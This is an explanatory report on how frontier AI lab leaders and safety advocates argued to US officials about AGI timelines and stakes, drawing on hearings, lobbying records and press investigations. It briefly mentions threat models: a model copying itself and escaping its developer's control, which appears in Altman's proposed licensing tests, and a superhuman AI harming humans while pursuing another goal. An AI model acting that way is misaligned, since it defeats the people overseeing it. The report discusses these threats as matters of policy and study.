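# How Frontier AI Lab Leaders Took Their Case About AGI to Governments, 2015 to 2026

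## The question and how it can be tested

OpenAI and Anthropic are American frontier labs, companies that train some of the world's most capable general AI models. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Over the past decade, the leaders of both labs have told governments that AI able to do most intellectual work could be only a few years away and will matter a great deal for national security. Campaigners, researchers and funders outside the labs have made a similar case to many of the same officials, with more emphasis on the danger. People dispute how much officials learned from the labs and how much the labs owed to these outsiders.

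OpenAI usually calls its goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Billy Perrigo's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (TIME, August 2025) defines it as a system that does almost any task better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) found that people use the term loosely, for anything from a nearly omniscient machine to software that can replace most office workers. Anthropic prefers "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed a Nobel laureate in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. The labs told governments that AGI could come soon and that it would decide much about security, wealth or human survival. This report calls these two claims together the "AGI stakes", though an official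 can accept either one and doubt the other.

In this report, "safety advocates" are the people and groups outside the labs who urge governments to act on severe risks from advanced AI, and the funders who support them. The Center for AI Safety and Pause AI are examples of such groups, and Open Philanthropy has been a major funder.

### Why it matters who told them

If governments race to build AGI once they believe it is near and decisive, advocates who spread that belief would have helped cause the race they fear. Landau-Taylor makes this charge. He argues that if advocates persuade Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, Washington will develop it for military use, as he says it has done with every powerful new technology of the past hundred years, rather than regulate it to a halt. He says that in 2013 he put the arms-race objection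 to leading figures in the movement, who agreed that the outcome was plausible and went ahead.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined the terms for this worry in *Information Hazards*. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An attention hazard is the special case in which the information is already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to it. Bostrom explains that an adversary has to work out which of countless ways to do damage are worth pursuing, and can learn from a public debate about defending against viral attacks that viral weapons are promising. AGI fits the pattern fairly well. The writer Vernor Vinge published a prediction of superhuman machine intelligence in 1993, so briefing a defense official on the idea reveals no secret, but it makes the idea a higher priority for the official.

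Bostrom does not argue for silence in his paper. He warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because secrecy suggests that the idea is valuable. He would like to believe that studying a risk reduces it on balance, though he allows that studying existential risk might do net harm. His definition also covers only true information, so if the labs and the advocates are wrong about AGI, the harm from a race they provoked would fall outside it.

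Whether a race would be harmful is disputed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House collection commissioned with the RAND Corporation, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Either way, how much of the harm or benefit can be attributed to the advocates depends on what governments would have learned without them. One commenter, replying to Landau-Taylor on the forum LessWrong, observed that more and more people are becoming aware of AI progress anyway.

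### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, a government has a 0.8 probability of grasping the AGI stakes by 2030 if no advocate ever speaks to it, and a 0.9 probability given the advocates' work. The advocates therefore add 10 percentage points. If the government does grasp the stakes, and the advocates never put anyone off the idea, the probability that it did so because of them is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one in nine. If the probability without advocates were 0.3 instead, they would add 60 points, and the probability that the government grasped the stakes because of them would be two in three. Much of the argument over blame is therefore about the probability without advocates, which depends largely on the labs' own dealings with governments.

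The probability for a single year can hide an effect on timing. Take a second invented case, in which the chance that the government has grasped the stakes rises over five years and ends at the same level either way:

| By the end of year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advocates | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| With advocates | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At year five the advocates have added nothing, but the gaps in the earlier years sum to 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1. Counting at the end of each year, the government has therefore known for an average of 1.1 years longer.

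A year or more could matter a good deal. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* describes two cases in which American experts pressed for a crash program against a rival that turned out not to be racing. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt about an atomic bomb in August 1939, but Germany decided against a large bomb program in June 1942. An official panel warned of a "missile gap" in 1957, but in 1961 American intelligence could find only four Soviet intercontinental missiles, against about forty American ones. Belfield thinks it plausible that the experts brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and the missile build-up by around five years. These are one author's judgments about what would have happened otherwise, and they assume that Washington would not have started crash programs unprompted. Still, they show why it is an incomplete defense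 to say that governments would have found out eventually.

Advocates may also change how a government acts on the belief. Suppose a government that grasps the stakes races with probability 0.7 if it has heard only from the labs, and 0.6 if it has also heard the advocates' warnings. Even if advocates raise the chance that it grasps the stakes from 0.8 to 0.9, the overall chance of a race falls slightly, from 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

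### Independence of access, message and effect

"Without the advocates" can mean that advocates stayed away from governments while the labs carried on as they did, or that the advocates' movement never existed. Landau-Taylor holds that the movement's arguments inspired OpenAI's founders. If he is right, removing the movement would also remove part of the labs' message. It therefore helps to split the labs' independence into three parts.

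A lab had independent access if it got a hearing without help from safety advocates. The evidence is mostly routine records, such as letters of invitation, ministers' published diaries, visitor logs and emails that later become public. A committee's invitation to a chief executive because his product is widely covered in the press counts as independent access, while a meeting set up by an advocacy group's adviser counts against it.

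Independence of message means that a lab formed its claims without the advocates. The evidence for this is older texts and staff histories. If a lab's submission to a government repeats an argument that advocates published years earlier, and the submission's writers used to work for those advocates, independence looks doubtful. Holden Karnofsky, who once helped to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and discussed both the job and his views on AGI in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. A career like his shows that ideas could have passed between the two groups, but not which way they went or whether the lab would have reached the same view unaided.

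Independence of effect means that a lab changed officials' minds without the advocates' help, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. The best evidence is an official's own account of what changed their mind, or a policy change that follows contact with the lab and reflects something specific to that contact. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) reviews three methods of measuring lobbying influence. Process-tracing follows the steps from a group's lobbying to a decision. It tends to understate influence, because researchers may miss what happened in private meetings and conclude that the group had no effect. Surveys of "attributed influence" ask participants who mattered, so they measure perceptions. Measures of "preference attainment" compare the outcome with what each group wanted. They tend to overstate influence, because a group can get what it wanted for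 other reasons. Dür recommends combining methods and warns that lobbyists and officials both have motives to misreport.

Each kind of independence can hold without the others. For example, a lab leader might be invited because of his product, repeat an argument he took from an advocate's book, and leave his listeners' beliefs unchanged.

### The five channels and the records they leave

The labs have reached officials through public testimony, private meetings, written submissions, paid lobbying, and previews or tests of their models. Testimony leaves by far the fullest record: a transcript, usually a video, a prepared statement, and often written answers to later questions. It is good evidence of what a lab wanted to say in public. Private meetings leave at most a diary entry or a photograph, and any account of what was said comes later, from people with reputations to protect.

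Written submissions record a company's exact words and the date. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Agencies do not post every comment, however. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and had to obtain 146 of the comments through freedom of information requests. In the 2,664 comments they analyzed, businesses offered less evidence than other commenters, after accounting for length. A company's submission is therefore better evidence of what the company wanted than of what anyone learned from it.

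Model previews and tests let officials see or examine a system before release. They may be the most persuasive channel, since officials can watch the system work. They are also among the least visible, because contracts, trade secrets or classification often cover them, and the public learns only what the lab or the agency chooses to publish.

Federal law requires quarterly reports on paid lobbying, but these reports don't show whether a lab's lobbyists mentioned AGI. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials from the White House and Commerce Department. OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the same quarter, according to Quartz (2026). The U.S.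 House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) lists what the reports must include: spending to the nearest $10,000, the specific issues, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the names of the registered lobbyists who worked on those issues. A lab need not report which official it met, on what day, or what its lobbyist said.

The definitions in the U.S. Lobbying Disclosure Act also leave out the lab leaders in particular. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their working time for the client on lobbying over three months. The House guidance gives the example of a defense contractor's chief executive who flies to Washington to see a Pentagon official about a contract. The company must count the plane ticket and a share of his salary, but it does not list his name. The act's definition of a lobbying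 contact excludes testimony, speeches, articles, comments in public proceedings, written answers to an official's request for specific information, and communications that nobody could report without breaking secrecy law. Preparing such material can still count as lobbying activity when it supports other contacts. The rules also don't cover contacts with most career civil servants, so a lab can brief a department's senior technical staff and have nothing to report. The act applies only to lobbying of the federal government, so it leaves out every meeting in London or Brussels.

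### Three ways to misread the evidence

What followed a meeting was not necessarily its result. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a classified planning exercise across several agencies to prepare for AGI's possible arrival. Altman first testified to the Senate in May 2023, after the White House had begun this work, so his testimony could not have prompted it. The labs or advocates may still have had influence, since lab leaders could have reached officials privately before 2022.

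Similar text in a lab's proposals and a government's policy is also weak evidence that the lab's case about AGI persuaded the government. An administration can adopt a lab's proposals while rejecting its reasons. TIME judged that the AI Action Plan gave the top AI companies many of their greatest policy wishes, yet the plan never mentions AGI. Dean Ball, who worked on it in the White House, described "a lot of skepticism" there about the idea that AI might rapidly improve itself. Other companies were also lobbying on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbyists' income from AI work in 2025 at almost $130 million, with Microsoft, Meta and Google in the lead. Large organizations may also get what they want without much lobbying. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during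 the Covid-19 pandemic, found that larger organizations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. The survey measured perceptions in an unusual period, but it gives a reason to be cautious about crediting lobbying when a government's decision matches a big company's wishes.

Officials may also cite a lab to support a view they already held. Tran and colleagues describe an analysis of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Its author argues that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court. Politicians have similar reasons to quote a famous chief executive. A quotation is therefore stronger evidence of a lab's influence when records show that the official doubted or ignored the claim before contact with the lab.

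## 2015 to 2022: OpenAI approaches Washington before ChatGPT

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and several researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Altman had written publicly that year about the danger of superhuman machine intelligence, and in May he had emailed Musk to propose a Manhattan Project for AI. The journalist Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman with Ronan Farrow for the New Yorker, described the email in the WNYC Studios interview *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Marantz said that in Altman's analogy, Google took the place of the Nazis when the subject was business, and China did when it was national security.

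Few people outside the technology industry had heard of OpenAI before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then its staff had testified to Congress at least three times and, if Farrow and Marantz are right, Altman had asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars.

### The Senate hearing of November 2016

Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified to a Senate subcommittee on November 30, 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the hearing and invited the witnesses, according to his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. The other witnesses were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. No safety advocate appears to have been involved in Brockman's invitation, so his testimony counts as independent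 access.

Before any witness spoke, including OpenAI's, Cruz warned that ceding leadership in AI to China, Russia or other governments could have national security implications. He drew his evidence about China from the Wall Street Journal.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman agreed that the United States had a lead in AI but "hardly a monopoly". He noted that Chinese teams had won the top categories of a Stanford-led image recognition contest that year, and that South Korea had announced a billion-dollar AI fund. He concluded that the United States must lead in developing AI. He wrote very little about AGI. One paragraph explained that the field was moving from narrow systems, which do one thing well, to general ones that can solve many tasks and improvise when they run into trouble. He gave no date, and cautioned that advanced AI had seemed just around the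 corner for decades.

His requests were modest, and none was for OpenAI itself. He wanted more federal money for basic research, saying "We cannot do too much of it" (Route Fifty, 2016). The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI work in 2015. He also wanted public contests to measure progress, and regular meetings between industry and a government subcommittee on AI.

Brockman told the senators that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and that it was more important to answer the questions that people could answer now, according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). An estimate that wide gave senators little reason to hurry. In Senate testimony in 2025, Altman recalled the same range to show how far the science had advanced since then.

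The senators also asked about danger. Cruz brought up Skynet, the machine intelligence that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and asked whether Musk was right to worry about "summoning the demon". Musk was then co-chair of OpenAI with Altman, so the senator's picture of the danger came from one of the lab's own leaders, though through the press rather than the lab's testimony. According to the Computing Research Association (CRA) in *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016), the witnesses agreed that the technology of the day posed no imminent threat but thought it was time to start considering the problem. The senators most often heard recommendations for federal investment in basic research, according to CRA.

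### What Altman reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017

The following year, Altman reportedly made a much more urgent case in private. According to Farrow and Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker article, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, he told U.S. intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state program on the scale of the wartime bomb effort, and that OpenAI urgently needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. Kanchwala (2026) summarized the account in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*.

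The officials asked for evidence. Altman replied, "I've heard things." He made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof, but never supplied it. Intelligence officials investigated and found no evidence of such a program. One of them told the magazine, "It was just being used as a sales pitch."

This account relies on unnamed officials. No record of the meetings has become public, and the published summaries don't say which agency the officials worked for. Farrow said he and Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people and spoke to Altman more than a dozen times by the end of fact-checking, so Altman probably had a chance to respond. Neither Altman nor OpenAI seems to have answered this charge in public.

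Even if the account is accurate, Altman may have believed what he said, and the official who called it a "sales pitch" could only infer his motive. China's government published an ambitious national AI plan in July 2017, and Altman could have heard an exaggerated version of it or a rumor about something else. The officials' failure to find a program doesn't prove that none existed, but the original Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and a Chinese program of anything like that size would have been hard to hide.

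The 2017 meetings are a partial counterexample to the worry that experts start races. Washington began crash programs in Belfield's cases of the atomic bomb and the missile gap, but this time officials asked for evidence first, and OpenAI did not go on to receive government money on the scale of those programs.

They also suggest that the China race argument predates ChatGPT. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) says American talk of an escalating race to AGI began after ChatGPT's release, and calls it misleading. According to the New Yorker, Altman was using the argument in private five years before that release, and seven years before a congressional commission called for an American AGI Manhattan Project.

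### The "countries plan"

Meanwhile, OpenAI's executives were discussing another way to raise money from governments. In 2017, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as its policy and ethics adviser. In an early presentation, Hedley outlined how OpenAI might avert a catastrophic arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman couldn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money and how to win.

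Brockman proposed instead that OpenAI enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. Farrow and Marantz base this account on several interviews and records from the time. As Hedley recalled, the reasoning seemed to be that it had worked for nuclear weapons. He was appalled that colleagues who accepted that AGI might be the most destructive technology ever invented would consider selling it to Vladimir Putin. The idea became known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan". According to several people involved and documents from the time, executives grew more enthusiastic about it.

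Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that Brockman's goal was to set up a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation needed to fund OpenAI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had held back. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to pay OpenAI. Paying gives a country an advantage if its rival doesn't pay, and keeps it from falling behind if its rival does. If each benefit is worth more than the money, both countries pay, and both have spent the money without getting ahead.

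Clark said the plan made it "kind of dangerous" for a country not to fund OpenAI. The plan could only have worked on governments that already believed the stakes of AGI were high. A government that thought AGI was a century away would see no loss in letting a rival fund the work.

Executives discussed the plan with at least one potential donor, but Farrow and Marantz don't report that anyone proposed it to a government. An unnamed junior researcher recalled thinking at a company meeting that the plan was insane. OpenAI abandoned it later that month, after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought Altman had always been more concerned about losing staff than about the risk of a war between great powers. That is an inference about Altman's motives, and it is less certain than the account of what happened.

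OpenAI disputes the significance of the episode more than its existence. Farrow told WNYC that the company called it one of many ideas it considered for a time. Marantz added that OpenAI said in its defense that it had talked about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it. That is hard to reconcile with Clark's account, in which the whole purpose was to obtain funding, though the executives may have discussed more than one version.

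Both named witnesses have some reason to be critical. Clark left to co-found Anthropic with Amodei, and Hedley helped organize a public campaign in 2025 against OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) noted that the New Yorker article also draws on memos about Altman by Amodei and by Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, both of whom went on to start rival companies. However, Farrow said that he and Marantz spent months looking into damaging claims about Altman's personal life that rivals were spreading, and rejected them for lack of evidence. The countries plan is much better supported than the story of the intelligence meetings, because it has named witnesses, documents from the time and a partial admission from the company.

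Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the episode as a security concern in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast from the national security publication Lawfare. In September 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) relayed another report that OpenAI had considered partnerships with China and Russia before Amodei left.

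### Brockman tells the House that AGI may come sooner than expected

OpenAI testified twice to the House of Representatives in 2018. On April 18, Clark testified to an oversight subcommittee about ethics, the workforce, and the need to measure and forecast AI progress (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). On June 26, Brockman appeared before two subcommittees of the House Science Committee and made the case for AGI directly.

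The members had already heard of AGI. Barbara Comstock of Virginia, who chaired the session, defined the term in her opening statement and said AGI was decades away, according to the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). She also quoted Musk's warning to a meeting of state governors in July 2017, while he was still co-chair of OpenAI, that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". Comstock added that her constituents were more concerned with cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. The first witness, Tim Persons, was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress and advises it. He testified that general AI was unlikely to arrive fully "for decades if at all".

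Greg Brockman defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he explained that AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power. He argued that data was becoming less of a constraint because newer systems could learn from ordinary text or generate their own data through practice. For example, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day.

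OpenAI had found that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Under Moore's law, the traditional guide to hardware progress, computing power doubles every 18 months and would have grown only about 12-fold in the same time. Brockman compared the increase to a phone battery that once lasted a day and now lasted 800 years. He expected the trend to continue for at least five more years, even without a hardware breakthrough, by which time the battery would last 100 million years.

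Brockman said he didn't know whether this would be enough to develop AGI or whether the field would need some new idea. He concluded only that "we can't confidently rule it out". His caution was appropriate, because he had evidence about how fast computing power was growing but none about how much of it AGI would require. His conclusion was still a large change from 2016, when he had put general AI at least ten years away.

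He asked governments to measure AI progress and lay the foundations for international coordination, not to start a crash program. He told Jerry McNerney of California that no new agency was necessary. In his written testimony, he warned that a military arms race toward AGI would pressure developers to deploy it before adequately verifying its safety, and that a more adversarial climate would make a good outcome less likely. This is close to the opposite of the case Altman had reportedly made to intelligence officials the year before, and of the thinking behind the countries plan.

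Debbie Lesko of Arizona asked which countries were the major players. Brockman ranked the United States "possibly top of the list", said that China and many European countries were investing heavily, and recommended coordination on safety and ethics. He did not mention a Chinese AGI project. A public hearing is a poor place to reveal intelligence, but he could have repeated a general warning if OpenAI had thought it well founded. He and the other witnesses did agree with Randy Weber of Texas that losing dominance in AI would leave the country badly placed to compete.

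Several members noticed Brockman's claims about timing, but few pursued them. Daniel Lipinski of Illinois asked why Brockman and the GAO disagreed. Persons replied that many people in the field were mildly skeptical about rapid progress to general AI, because human intelligence is hard to mimic and nobody has properly defined it. Lipinski, short of time, then moved on to jobs. The GAO already knew OpenAI's views when it expressed this skepticism, because OpenAI had taken part in the GAO's study of AI in 2017.

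Comstock followed up with written questions about what research would best advance AGI and how individuals or states might use it in attacks, according to the printed record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence*. Brockman answered that advanced AI could make attacks more likely, easier to mount and harder to trace. He also wrote that progress toward AGI would probably need the intellectual environment of universities, the resources of industry and the flexibility of a startup. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had testified beside him, cautioned the committee against making AGI the focus. She wrote that researchers had reached little consensus on whether the distinction between AGI and AI made sense.

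Bill Foster of Illinois was the member most receptive to Brockman's argument. A former particle physicist who had used neural networks in the 1990s, he said that growth in computing power would bring a huge leap even without better algorithms, and that the change was coming faster than many people in politics understood. His belief also owed something to a report on malicious uses of AI that Brockman's testimony cited. Foster had stayed up late reading it, and told the room that "it is real". OpenAI had written the report with researchers from several other institutions, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

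### China's plan and the National Security Commission on AI

Washington heard little about AGI from its other sources on AI in these years. In an October 2016 report on the future of AI, published a month before Cruz's hearing, the White House accepted the view of most private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030, according to *China's Advanced AI Research* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CSET calls the plan aspirational. It set targets for the size of China's AI industry and covered uses from manufacturing to defense. It mentioned general AI only briefly, in a list of topics for theoretical research. An official who read the plan would have learned that China meant to compete broadly in AI, but would have found little sign of a crash program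 for AGI.

American politicians used similar evidence. At the 2018 House hearing, Lamar Smith of Texas, who chaired the full committee, cited an estimate that China would invest $7 billion in AI through 2030. He compared this with the $600 million that the Defense Department had spent on unclassified AI work in 2016. He argued for speeding up American work on AI and quantum computing, but did not mention AGI.

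Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that August to advise on AI and defense. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its 15 members included Horvitz, Moore and Chien, the three other witnesses who had testified with Brockman in 2016, but nobody from OpenAI. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the country was unprepared to compete with China in AI, and recommended raising federal spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. The commission covered AI in general, including weapons, intelligence work, computer chips and the supply of skilled people, and AGI was marginal to its recommendations.

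By 2021, many officials believed that AI mattered for national security and that China was the main rival. OpenAI had said so too, but Cruz had said it before Brockman spoke, and the commission's members came largely from bigger companies, universities and government. OpenAI added the claim that AGI might be close. It had not needed advocates' help to reach officials with that claim, and few of those who heard it seem to have been persuaded.

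Altman got the billions he wanted from Microsoft, which made its first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion, in July 2019. The earliest known sign that the White House was taking AGI seriously is the classified planning exercise that Sullivan began in 2022. No public record connects it to OpenAI's approaches of 2016 to 2018.

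## May 2023: Altman before the Senate

Sam Altman testified to Congress for the first time on May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Thirteen senators attended, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Four of them did not sit on the subcommittee that held the hearing. Altman asked them to license the most powerful AI models because, he said, AGI was approaching. Most of the senators wanted to talk about jobs, elections, copyright and children.

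### How Altman came to testify

ChatGPT made the hearing possible. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said it could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". Altman also sought out lawmakers himself. By early June he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). In January he previewed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March, at an off-the-record breakfast for members that the Aspen Institute, a think tank, had organized. He later told Ted Lieu, a California congressman with a computer science degree, that AI could cut the working week from five days to one.

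On May 4, Altman and Dario Amodei went to the White House with the heads of Microsoft and Google. They met Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials, and President Biden dropped by. According to a short account by the White House (2023), they discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate them and how to protect them from attackers. In this account, the officials did most of the warning. They wanted "to share concerns about the risks", including risks to national security. The account doesn't mention AGI, but at least one official already took the idea seriously. Jake Sullivan, one of the nine, had started the government's classified planning for AGI the year before.

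On the same trip, Altman discussed regulation and China's AI development with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. He returned to Washington on May 15 for a dinner at the Capitol that Lieu and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted for about 60 House members. Altman took questions for more than two hours and demonstrated ChatGPT by asking it to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu. Anna Eshoo, co-chair of the House AI caucus, said members were "learning a great deal from Sam Altman", according to Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023). House leaders had been looking for ways to teach members about AI. Goba (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* that Speaker Kevin McCarthy had already taken some to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a crash course.

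All of this counts as independent access, because Altman made his own introductions or got them from congressional leaders and a general-purpose think tank, and no safety advocate appears in the record as a go-between. But his warnings helped him gain access. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the hearing, told Altman he had been "very constructive in calling attention to the pitfalls", and said this was why the senators wanted him there.

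Safety advocates had a smaller part. Blumenthal entered into the record a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but no one from the institute testified. The other two witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing systems like ChatGPT.

### What Altman wrote and said about AGI

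In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) mentioned AGI almost entirely to describe OpenAI. He wrote that the company existed to make sure AGI benefits all of humanity, that its directors had a legal duty to that mission, and that its nonprofit parent would govern any AGI technology. He did not say when AGI might arrive or what it might do to national security or human survival. He wrote instead about current uses of AI, including tutoring software and a landscaper with dyslexia who credited AI-written emails with helping him win a $260,000 contract. He described current models as "large-scale statistical prediction machines" that worked much like the autocomplete on a phone.

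Altman said more about AGI aloud than in his written testimony, mostly in answer to questions. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) has "AI" where the written version of his opening remarks mentions the benefits of "AGI", although this could be a transcription error. He discussed AGI most fully when Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked what kind of licensing could cover so vast a technology. She pointed out, and Altman agreed, that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without licensing. He wanted licensing for the time "as we head towards artificial general intelligence", which he said might be a long way off, and he thought the country should treat AGI as seriously as other very powerful technologies.

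Hirono said she agreed, and that with AGI "we're talking about major harms". She doubted that Congress could easily write rules for problems that had not yet arisen. She seems to have been the only senator to use the term AGI.

Near the end of the hearing, Altman raised the subject again. He said the senators were right to spend most of their time on current risks but should also discuss more capable systems, which were perhaps "not super far" away. Blumenthal replied that the danger might be closer than many people appreciated. Altman's two remarks on timing are compatible, but they gave legislators little to base plans on, and he offered no evidence for either. Greg Brockman had made a more detailed case to the House in 2018, when he presented OpenAI's figures on the growth of computing power.

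### The 2015 quotation

Early in the questioning, Blumenthal read out a line from 2015 in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. The line comes from Altman's essay *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which does not discuss jobs. In it, Altman argues that a superhuman machine could wipe people out without malice while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands.

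Altman did not correct him. He replied that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that the jobs of the future would be better. Montgomery talked about retraining workers. Marcus guessed that AGI might be 50 years away and would eventually replace a large share of human jobs. He added that he did not believe employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is".

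When Blumenthal let him respond, Altman said his worst fears were that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. He did not mention extinction, but two weeks later he signed a public statement that did.

Altman may have been answering Blumenthal's question, which was about jobs. He may also have judged that talk of human extinction would alienate a friendly audience. Whatever his reasons, the exchange is poor evidence that OpenAI taught the senators about the AGI stakes. Blumenthal took one of the starkest statements of the danger as a warning about unemployment. Altman gave his fuller answer only because Marcus pressed for it, and Marcus was close to the advocates' side, having signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month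 pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Later, Hawley read out a list he had been keeping of AI's possible harms and asked, "Did I miss anything?" He had listed lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behavior and opinions, and damage to free elections, none of which required AGI.

The quotation also helps test whether OpenAI's message was independent. Altman published the essay in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, when public debate about existential risk from AI was growing. He called Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic. In the second part, which LessWrong reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, he thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" Amodei. The seven also included Holden Karnofsky, who was then building up Open Philanthropy, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran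 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had warned about superhuman AI for more than a decade.

Altman was at the hearing because of his company's product, but the most alarming words quoted there came out of the advocates' own debate. The essay containing them recommends the movement's best-known book, and several of the movement's leading figures read the essay in draft, so it can't count as an independent source. This doesn't prove that they gave Altman the idea. People who read a draft may change very little in it, and he also drew on his time as a student in Stanford's AI lab, where he learned that programs often reach their goals in unexpected ways.

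### How the licensing plan would work

John Kennedy of Louisiana gave Altman his best chance to explain what he wanted. Kennedy asked each witness to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed three:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. It could take the license away from a company that broke its safety standards.
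2. The standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. One example was whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.
3. Independent experts, as well as the company and the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Altman's written statement asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" without proposing a new agency or saying who would run them. At the hearing, Marcus called for one before Altman did. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, who compared AI to nuclear power, then asked Altman whether a nimble agency should oversee his work, and Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic. Montgomery disagreed. IBM wanted existing agencies to regulate particular uses of AI, and she conceded only that some tools might need a license.

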